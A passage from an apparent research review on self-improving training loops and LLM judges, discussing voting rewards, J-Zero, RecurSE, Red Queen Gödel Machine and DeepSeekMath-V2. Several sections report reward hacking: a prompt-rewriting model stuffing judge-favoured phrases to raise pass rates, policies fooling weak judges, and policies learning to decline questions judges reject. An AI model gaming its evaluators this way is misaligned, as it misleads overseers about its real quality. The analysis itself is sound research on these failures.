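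It is less obvious why voting should help at all. On a single question, voting works like sharpening, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that it reinforces the most common answer whether or not that answer is right. But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each training update adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to shared weights. In most of their measurements, a problem's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

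Wrong votes therefore matter only if they push the weights in a common direction. If their directions are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems. The useful signal has a consistent direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of problems. Quadrupling the batch then halves the relative error. The table compares updates for Qwen3-1.7B with the update from correct answers. An alignment of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can raise the estimate slightly above 1.

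| Source of the reward | Rewards that are wrong | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, some flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, more flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |

At the same error rate, random mistakes did not damage the direction, while rule-based mistakes nearly destroyed it. This also explains how voting can correct a policy's most common answer when that answer is wrong, which ideal sharpening never does. In one run with a larger model, the most common answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps it was right on 13 of them, because of what the model had learned from other problems.

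Even if errors cancel within each step, a long run may not produce a good result. On a standard mathematics test, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 75% to 77% after training with voting and to 85% after training with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps overlapped slightly, so errors accumulated a little faster than they would have if they were purely random. Their runs ended long before the point at which Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed.

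### Errors that follow a rule

A judge's bias toward certain phrases resembles the length rule because it favours the same kind of answer on every question. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from automated contract review. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another, which had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge favoured, although nobody had told it which terms those were. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not get better at finding faults.

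Wahi concludes that optimisation exploits a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. That is right for this error but too general, since the voting errors largely averaged out. The outcome also depends on the type of loop. Wahi's system changed only the instructions and kept a rewrite if the measured pass rate didn't fall, so a single exploit found by chance could come to dominate. His test sets were also small, most with fewer than 20 cases.

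Researchers knew the general pattern from learned reward models. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training a policy toward a higher reward-model score first improved its real performance and then made it worse, an effect known as over-optimisation. Later work combined several reward models, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) attributes the remaining problem partly to errors that the models share. It also finds that if several judges systematically reject the same kind of correct answer, the policy learns to decline questions of that kind, and combining those judges into a jury doesn't prevent this.

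In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics, using frozen judges to reward their answers. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy on new problems, even early in training, but the judge came to accept more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded its acceptance rate. With a weak judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% as the judge came to accept every answer. With the best judge, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. Better judges were generally fooled less, though 12 pairings were too few to show whether this was due to the judge's own quality or its advantage over the policy. Rewarding correct answers instead of those the judge accepted raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so for that policy at least, training with a judge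 missed a gain that was possible.

Training can't enlarge a judge's mistake unless the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. A policy seeded to leave out the box began to exploit this judge after about 150 steps. An ordinary policy left out the box only 5 times in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the judge. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a rare exploit, so the absence of exploitation in a short run is weak evidence that a longer run will also avoid it.

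The policy's prior knowledge also affects how much error it can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answer keys with varying shares of wrong answers. Qwen models, which had seen much mathematics in pretraining, tolerated the errors well on mathematics problems. Llama models did worse on new problems once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. More mathematical pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, allowed a Llama model to learn from the same kind of faulty key. A loop that moves into unfamiliar subjects loses this protection, and its judge is also likely to become less reliable there.

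## Whether a judge trained inside the loop lifts the ceiling

If a fixed judge limits the policy, training the judge as well might remove the limit, but a closed loop contains no correct verdicts for the judge to learn from. Researchers have tried several substitutes for such verdicts since early 2024, and their results are the most direct test so far of whether judge and policy can improve together.

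### Learning from the model's own verdicts

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model would get better at judging as a by-product of learning to answer. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only judgments that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored them out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring reply to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process once.

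GPT-4 compared the model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons after training on the human examples alone, 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. Its judging improved more slowly. It agreed with human rankings of paired replies 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4% and 81.7%, although self-training added no examples of judging. A model trained on the human-written replies but not on the judging examples agreed 65.1% of the time, so the human judging examples added 13.6 points, compared with 3 from two rounds of self-training. Some of the gain in answering may be illusory, because the average reply grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,600, and language-model judges tend to favour long replies. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

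*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train a model's judgment directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts, judged its answers, and compared pairs of its own judgments of the same answer. It trained on both the answers and the judgments it preferred. Over four rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the judge training it reached 35.5%, so most of the gain came from training on answers.

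Training the judge soon biased it toward high scores. The same model that scored the answers also compared the judgments, which gave it another chance to apply the same biases. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, the model favoured the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the average score it gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Agreement with human rankings improved early, but the improvement did not last. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. By the fourth, the model agreed with GPT-4 about which of its own answers were best and worst 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the version without judge training.

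### How J-Zero trains its judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling the judge's training pairs without using the judge. A *challenger* writes tasks, a *solver* answers them, and the judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The challenger and solver start as copies of one small model (Qwen3-4B-Base in the main analysis). The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters.

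In each round, the challenger trains to write tasks that the solver handles badly. Its reward for a well-formed task is

1 − (average score of the solver's answers) − (penalty for resembling other tasks)

so a task on which the solver averages 0.6 earns 0.4 before the penalty. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, with the judge's scores as rewards. Finally, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

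- *Role pairs.* The solver and the challenger answer the same task. The solver has practised answering and the challenger has practised only writing tasks, so the method labels the solver's answer as better.
- *Subtask pairs.* The challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The method labels the combined answer as better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

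Training the judge on the subtask pairs relies on the optimists' third premise, that extra computation produces better work. If the combined answer is better, the judge learns to recognise work slightly better than the solver can yet produce in one attempt.

For each pair, let *d* be the judge's raw score for the answer labelled better, minus its raw score for the other. Training reduces

ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

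This loss is 0.13 if the judge scores the labelled answer 2 points above the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore changes the judge most where its scores contradict the label, which improves the judge if the label is right and makes it worse if the label is wrong.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with R-Zero and G-Zero, two other methods that generate their own tasks. R-Zero uses majority votes, and G-Zero trains the solver on pairs of answers built with hints from the challenger. Both peaked in round 2 and then declined, while J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended in round 10.

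The table gives average scores for the 4-billion-parameter model at each method's best round. The checkable tasks come from eleven benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following. Other language models graded the answers to the open-ended tasks.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
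| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero without subtask pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero without role pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The checkable tasks are the more important test, because a policy can't raise those scores just by learning what a judge rewards. Training the judge added 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones. The version with a frozen judge improved at the same rate for about three rounds and then levelled off, as the critics would predict. Since the two versions differ only in whether the judge learns, this comparison is the best evidence that a trained judge can improve a policy more than a fixed one can.

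With its judge frozen, J-Zero still gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 when the judge was trained in the loop. Most of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks therefore came from starting with a good reward model.

Training a 3-billion-parameter judge instead of freezing it added 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. When frozen, this smaller judge led to a higher open-ended score than the larger frozen judge did (19.6 against 16.4), so a difference of a few points on those tasks may not reflect the judge's quality. When the policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the whole J-Zero method added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. That model had already learned to follow instructions, and some of the Qwen model's larger gain may have come from learning to do the same.

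The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models with labels from outside the loop, rose slightly from 92.61% to 93.95%, which removes about 18% of its errors. Accuracy rose most, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell by 0.7 points on the easiest pairs. A judge that had only learned to favor elaborate answers would have done worse on the plain-style pairs.

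### Whether the assumed order holds

J-Zero assumes which answer in each pair is better, and Chu and colleagues checked those labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In round 1, Claude picked the solver's answer, which J-Zero labels as better, in 87.9% of role pairs. It picked the combined answer, also labeled as better, in only 21.1% of subtask pairs, because the solver was still too weak for splitting a task to help. The judge trained on both kinds of pairs equally, so only about 55% of its labels in that round matched Claude's choices, barely above chance.

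The subtask labels were right less than half the time until round 4, but their accuracy later rose to 70 to 80%. The role labels' accuracy fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder and the solver's advantage over the challenger shrank. Chu and colleagues describe the two kinds of pair as complementary, and by the later rounds roughly 70% of labels agreed with Claude.

The judge held up surprisingly well in the early rounds, probably in part because it trained for only eight small steps per round and so stayed close to the reward model it started as. Nothing inside the loop would have revealed that four fifths of the subtask labels were backwards. An average of 70% could also hide a class of tasks on which the assumption always fails. For instance, a poem assembled from separately written parts may be reliably worse than one written in a single attempt, and a judge trained on such pairs would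 acquire a new blind spot.

### "Zero data" and the ceiling

The paper's title says the system evolves "from zero data". That is accurate for the tasks and answers it trains on after the start, but the judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data that people and AI systems curated together. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge starts as an off-the-shelf model. Such a judge can give the policy new information, and the run with a frozen judge suggests that this explains a large part of the improvement.

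Some outside evidence also entered later, when the researchers chose which version of each model to count as the result. For every method, they kept the last version before the average benchmark score on either type of task began to fall. The scores were not used to train the models, but a closed loop would have had to choose a version without them.

J-Zero ran for only 150 solver updates, in ten rounds of 15. In Shafayat and colleagues' voting experiment, accuracy on the hardest training set rose for 400 to 600 steps before it collapsed. The steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent, but J-Zero's run is short enough that a later decline is quite possible. So far, J-Zero's results show a higher ceiling than a frozen judge allows, but they can't show that there is no ceiling.

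The theorem that a policy converges to a fixed judge's belief doesn't settle the question either, because J-Zero's judge changes during training. J-Zero is limited by its supply of informative pairs. Role pairs stop being informative once the solver and the challenger answer equally well. The same happens to subtask pairs when the solver does as well in one attempt as it does by splitting the task into parts, although harder tasks could restore the difference. Improvement could continue indefinitely only if splitting tasks kept producing better answers than single attempts on the challenger's new tasks.

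### Which errors the training pairs cover

An earlier experiment trained a judge on constructed pairs without training a policy. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads images and text. The model described images, then rewrote descriptions to include deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong number or colour. For questions with short answers, the researchers paired the model's most common answer with one of its other answers. The model then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers trained it on its written reasoning only when it chose the expected answer both times.

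Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, started at 0.383 and was 0.452, 0.521, 0.488 and 0.538 after the four successive rounds, though the abstract gives the final figure as 0.51. On a second benchmark it rose from 0.499 to 0.539. In both tests the judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the final judge did only slightly better. The share of pairs that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%, so later rounds also had more training data.

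The judge improved most on tests that resembled the constructed mistakes. Its score for detecting invented details rose from 0.304 to 0.514, but its score for judging safety rose only from 0.317 to 0.329, because the training pairs contained no harmful or biased replies. Results varied even within image description, where accuracy in judging correctness rose by 10 points on one set of images and fell by 6 on another with more varied content. Lin and colleagues stopped the loop when benchmark scores levelled off, so its length also depended on outside labels.

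### Learning what to look for

Judging an answer means deciding what to look for, then checking for it. Of these two steps, *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained only the first. One model, Qwen3-8B, learned both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a short list of criteria, for each question. A smaller frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored the answers against the rubric. The rubric writer earned more reward the further its criteria separated a preferred answer from a rejected one. In the main configuration, the preferred answer came from the current version of the model and the rejected one from an earlier version.

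This ordering assumes that the policy has been improving. If a new version picks up a bad habit, its answers are still labelled as better, and the rubric writer earns reward for criteria that favour the habit. J-Zero's pairs at least compare answers by how the models produced them, rather than only by which version of the policy is newer.

The assumption held well enough for 500 policy updates. The policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, most of which test mathematics, code, reasoning or knowledge. A policy trained with a frozen reward model from Skywork, the series that supplied J-Zero's judge, averaged 59.7%. But rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B gave 67.5%, so written criteria account for most of the difference. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3%, so training it alongside the policy added 1 point.

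The rubrics also became more specific. For one mathematics problem, the trained writer put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144, which turned a judgment about reasoning into a comparison of numbers. The model had to solve the problem to write that criterion. This approach resembles Zhou's commit-first judging and shares its weakness.

The frozen Skywork model scored 86.4% on a benchmark for judges but produced the worst policy, while the co-trained rubrics scored 46.0% and produced the best. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute the Skywork model's failure to over-optimisation. J-Zero's rise on RM-Bench is therefore only weak evidence that its judge became better at training a policy, and the comparison with the frozen judge matters more.

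### Judging that improves without training

The strongest support for the optimists' second premise, that learning to answer also teaches a model to judge, comes from an October 2026 experiment. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B as worker, judge and manager on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The manager wrote instructions for dividing a task among several copies of the model, and the judge compared the results to decide whether to keep a new set of instructions. The researchers then trained the model on the runs it had ranked highest, with the instructions removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to organise the work without them.

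They did this twice, training the model only on task runs. On three tasks it hadn't trained on, the final model beat the original in 69.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The model's agreement with those two judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. That improvement looks inconsistent with *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, which found that training models to answer did little to improve their judging. The results may differ because the runs in the newer experiment included a coordinating copy that checked the other copies' work, so the model practised checking without being trained to score anything.

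The result is promising, but the private task set had only twelve tasks, all written by GPT-5.5, and agreement with two stronger models doesn't prove that the judge is right. Nearly all the gain in judging came in the first cycle. Performance improved less on public benchmarks. The score rose from about 29% to 32% on one set of scientific programming tasks and fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on a test of command-line work, though that drop is within the variation between runs.

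Lee and colleagues also asked what limited the loop. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the manager, and a stronger manager found good instructions much sooner. In this loop, better judging would have added less than better ideas about what to try next.

### When the judge has to stop learning

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most nearly circular of the successful systems. A judge decides whether an answer meets each of several given criteria and writes out its reasoning. A second copy of the judge, updated after every training step, scores that reasoning from 0 to 4, and the score is the judge's reward.

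In an early design, the second copy answered yes or no, as the judge did. Training made both copies more inclined to say yes, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. After the researchers had the second copy give a number instead, the reward rose similarly, but accuracy also rose, from 72% to 79%. Training improved accuracy only after this small change in format, and the reward alone didn't show the difference.

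To decide when to stop, they used 100 prompts with human-checked verdicts. If *A* is the judge's accuracy on these and *e* is the average error of the second copy's scores as a fraction of the scale, their index is

*V* = [*A* + 2(1 − *e*)] ÷ 3

The error counts twice because a comparison between two scores can include the errors in both. For the 9-billion-parameter model, *V* peaked at 0.742 near step 130, where accuracy was 73.7%. That implies an average error of about a quarter of the scale, or one point out of four, so the rewards were imprecise even at this peak.

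| Measure | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 prompts, hard criteria only | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on a set covering all the criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical advice | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Someone who watched only the top row would have kept training and ended with a judge worse than the original on two of the other three measures. The top row uses human-checked labels, so even a measure anchored outside the loop can mislead if it covers too little.

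Letting the second copy learn helped. With a frozen copy, accuracy on the hard criteria reached only 62.7%. A fixed checker three times the size did nearly as well as the learning copy on those criteria, at 73.1%, but left the judge at 79.8% on medical advice, below where it started. A stronger judge, with 27 billion parameters, gained less, rising from 73.1% to 77.0% on the hard criteria. Liu and colleagues call the improvement bounded.

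Li and colleagues' judge came to reject nearly everything when they retrained it on its own verdicts. They conclude that a judge that changes with the model it supervises stops being an outside signal, and they recommend keeping it fixed. They cite an Anthropic system in which a separate, fixed evaluator outperformed one agent that did both the work and the evaluation. But that comparison didn't include an evaluator that learns, so it can't show that learning causes the problem. In both J-Zero and RecurSE, a learning judge did better than a frozen one.

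A more likely cause is what each judge could change. The drifting judge inferred its own criteria, so a stricter reading of what the user wanted could become the basis for an even stricter one. RecurSE's criteria came with the data, and J-Zero's labels came from how the models produced the answers. Li and colleagues give no figures for their experiment and did not rerun it with fixed criteria, which would be a simple test of this explanation.

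The table sets out how far each experiment was from a closed loop.

| Experiment | Parts that learned | Rounds | Source of the measurements | Outside evidence already used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | One model as policy and judge | 3, the first on human examples | GPT-4, human rankings | 4,830 examples based on human data; Claude 2 helped choose which versions to keep |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | One model as policy and judge | 4, with judge training in 2 | Mainly GPT-4 | An instruction-trained model; judging examples based on human rankings |
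| Lin and colleagues | Judge | 4 | Benchmark labels | Existing images and questions; benchmark scores for stopping |
| Chu and colleagues | Challenger, solver and judge | 10 | Answer keys; other models for open-ended tasks | The starting judge's preference data; benchmark scores for choosing a version |
| Li, Xin and colleagues | Policy and rubric writer | 500 policy updates in blocks of 50 | Twelve benchmarks, mostly with answer keys | About 271,000 existing prompts; a separately trained scoring model |
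| Lee and colleagues | One model as worker, judge and manager | 2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, public benchmarks | Tasks written by GPT-5.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge and its synchronised copy | 200 updates, best near 130 | Human-checked verdicts, outside benchmarks | Given criteria; answers from 16 models; 100 human-checked prompts for stopping |
| Li and colleagues | Judge | Several | Acceptance rate on unchanged replies | No given criteria or correct verdicts |

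## How much outside evidence the loop needs

A middle position between the optimists and the critics is that a small amount of outside evidence, used in the right place, may be enough to keep a loop improving. Most real loops already have some. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal selects the improvements, but people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Papers on models that correct their own answers without any outside signal have become rare.

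The survey ranks signals, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement with signals higher in the ranking. But the papers cover different tasks, and tasks with a proof checker or a test suite may be easier to improve on for other reasons. Comparing different amounts of outside evidence on the same task is more informative.

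### Replacing the judge only on outside labels

A loop can save its outside evidence for testing the judge and leave the judge to select the policy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built such a system on top of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system keeps an archive of codebases, each containing an agent that does the task, a judge and a third agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in periods called epochs:

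1. During an epoch, one judge stays frozen and scores the task agents' work.
2. Editing also produces new judges. The system tests them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels, such as papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new judge takes over only if it scores better than the old one on those examples.
4. The system then erases every record that depended on the old judge, and rescores earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

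Without the last step, an agent that scored well under a lenient judge would keep that score under a strict one. In a control run that kept the old records, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new judge took over.

The system gives each judge a score that the judge's true accuracy probably exceeds. A judge that is right on 9 out of 10 examples scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73, so a few lucky early answers aren't enough to win.

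A replacement can still be a mistake. Let *Q* be a judge's exact score on the labelled set, and suppose every estimate of it is within η of the truth. Iacob and colleagues prove that

*Q*(new judge) ≥ *Q*(old judge) − 2η

Suppose η is 0.01. The old judge's exact score is 0.80, but its measured score is 0.79. A challenger with an exact score of 0.781 and a measured score of 0.791 replaces it, so the exact score falls by 0.019. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.02 at every swap, so ten swaps could lower the exact score from 0.80 to 0.60 even though each new judge appeared better than the one before.

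The system could lose that much only if it measured each judge again at every swap and made new errors that favoured the replacement. If it kept its first estimate of each judge, the estimates could only rise from one swap to the next. The first and last estimates would each be within 0.01 of the truth, so the total loss could not exceed 0.02 after any number of swaps. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its labelled test results when the judge changes, so the most it could lose is probably closer to 0.02.

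Testing every judge on all the labels removes the estimation error, but it also limits the number of replacements. Each new judge must get at least one more label right than the last, so a judge that is right on 80 of 100 equally weighted labels can have at most 20 successors. After that, the loop needs new labels to confirm any further improvement.

### What the anchored judge added

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best coding agent from the Red Queen search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluation standard. The underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% at the same reasoning effort. The two searches performed about equally well at equal cost, but the Red Queen search kept improving after the other had stopped. Each result comes from a single search, so luck may explain part of the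 difference. The benchmark's tests also scored the coding agents during the search, so the search had more outside evidence than most kinds of work can supply.

Writing scientific papers has no such tests. There the learned judge alone scored the writer, and four AI reviewers graded the finished papers. The table gives the share of papers each reviewer accepted.

| AI reviewer | Writer from the fixed-judge search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, five times the cost |
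|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana reviewer (a fixed prompt) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The gain doesn't depend on the system grading its own work, since the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7% without the Red Queen reviewer. But no human expert graded the papers, and the AI reviewers' acceptance rates for one writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so they can't all be applying a sensible standard. The most lenient reviewer in the panel accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The experiment therefore shows that the papers became more acceptable to AI reviewers, but not whether they became better science.

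Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this leniency by rewarding new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous judge had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it agreed with 80% of the labelled decisions, fewer than the lenient reviewer did. The method also relies on the unchecked assumption that every AI paper the previous judge accepted is bad, much as J-Zero relies on an assumption about which answer in a pair is better. Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether they are.

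The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. A panel of three graders gave the Red Queen system's proofs an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-designed system. Without the Red Queen grader, the hand-designed system scored slightly higher, 4.08 to 4.03.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled set limits the judge. The judge can drift if the set is biased, and even a good set, which keeps the judge accurate, restricts it to the distinctions already in the labels.

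### A final round with true answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured what true answers add to a closed loop in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. In a closed round, the model judged its own solutions by repeated votes, while in a true-answer round, a program compared them with the correct ones. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles up to eight.

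| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One closed round | 40.7% |
| Two closed rounds | 43.3% |
| Three closed rounds | 44.1% |
| One true-answer round | 46.6% |
| One closed round, then one true-answer round | 53.2% |
| Two closed rounds, then one true-answer round | 52.6% |

After the first closed round, a second closed round added 2.6 points, while a round using true answers added 12.5. The closed figures are also somewhat inflated, because the table shows only the best of the four voting thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried in the second and third rounds. With the other three, the third round left the model below 43.3%, and a closed loop would have had no test scores with which to choose among the thresholds.

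Another experiment in the paper is the strongest evidence for the middle position. Its first round used puzzles with two or three people, and its second used puzzles with four or five.

| First round | Second round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 44.8% |
| True answers | Closed | 48.0% |
| Closed | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

Replacing true answers with the model's own verdicts did not lower the score in the first round, but lowered it by more than five points in the second. Because the harder puzzles always came second, true answers may matter more either in the later round or on harder puzzles. Both explanations are reasons against starting a loop with true answers and then switching to the model's own verdicts as the work gets harder.

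A larger model needed less outside evidence. Gemma 3 12B started at 47.5%. Training on solutions it had criticised and revised itself raised its score to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true answers. Self-revision therefore produced 87% as much improvement as true answers, with no outside signal. The same method did not improve the 1-billion-parameter model.

If this trend continued, stronger models would need less outside evidence, at least on puzzles like these. On open-ended training prompts, whose answers no program could check, one closed round raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test by only 1.6 points. Qi and colleagues also found that closed training on the puzzles raised the success rate of single attempts but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, as we would expect from sharpening.

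### Noticing that a metric has failed

Outside evidence can also reveal that a loop's own measure of progress has stopped working. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model without human intervention. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents trained and tested versions of the model, and another agent then rewrote the search strategy. The system had an internal test score and a score on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA reasoning competition.

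| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents found large improvements on equations, the weakest subject on the internal test, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The system then switched to looking for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. It finished at 0.86, 0.01 below the best human entry.

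Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the loop about its own search. The system did find that the equations were no longer limiting it, partly through a test in which it gave them less weight and the leaderboard score did not fall. But its developers had already given it a rule it couldn't edit, which gave the leaderboard priority and marked the difference between the two scores as worth watching. Round 3 would have been the best of the campaign by the internal score alone. The final gain on the leaderboard was also only 0.01, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

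The loop got very little information from the leaderboard. If each of the 32 trained versions had received one score with two decimal places, the scores together would have carried at most about 210 bits. That was enough to redirect several weeks of training, although someone first had to build a test with correct answers to produce the scores.

### Teaching a judge to find flaws

A judge can use the correct final answer to tell that a solution is wrong without learning where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get more information from each problem by using a full reference solution. A model that can't find a flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They ran two copies of Qwen3-8B as judges, one with the reference solution and one without. They trained the second to give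 the same feedback as the first and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. After training, the second judge worked without reference solutions.

In a test of the judge, the policy revised its solutions in response to feedback for up to 20 rounds. On the hardest science problems, the policy solved 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with an untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger, solved 8.0% on its own. On difficult mathematics problems, rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped very little, so the reference solutions provided most of the benefit.

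Wu and Raghunathan then trained the policy to use feedback. After 20 rounds of revision, a policy trained with the improved judge solved 43.3% of the mathematics problems, and one trained on its own feedback, without reference solutions, solved 39.4%. Both started from a model that solved 30.4%. Most of the gain therefore didn't need reference solutions, but neither version was a closed loop, because both were rewarded in training according to the correct final answers.

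Proofs are harder to check against outside evidence because they often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), human experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a judge to predict these scores and explain any flaws. The judge could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Experts therefore also graded the judge's explanations, and the researchers trained a second model on those grades to check whether each reported flaw was real. After they added this check to the judge's reward, the second model's average quality score for the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

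As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to grade, and the researchers gradually automated the labelling. The judge wrote several independent critiques of each proof, and further checks tested whether the flaws they reported were genuine. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score passed these checks, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed no flaws, it received full marks. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

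Like voting, this process can't correct a kind of error that the judge never detects. All the judge's critiques will miss the error, and the loop will label the proof as perfect.

The final results suggest such blind spots were not severe on competition problems. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the system scored 118 out of 120. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in the others. The loop ran for a time without new human labels and was still sound when people checked it again.

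### Whether anchored judgment transfers

The middle position would be much stronger if developers could train a judge where answers are checkable and then rely on it where they are not. The evidence for this is discouraging, even within mathematics. Shao and colleagues needed expert scores because they observed that models trained to reach correct final answers still accept proofs with obvious logical errors. Wu and Raghunathan found that training a policy on checkable answers made it only marginally better at checking its own solutions. Moving from final answers to proofs is a much smaller step than moving from mathematics to research plans.

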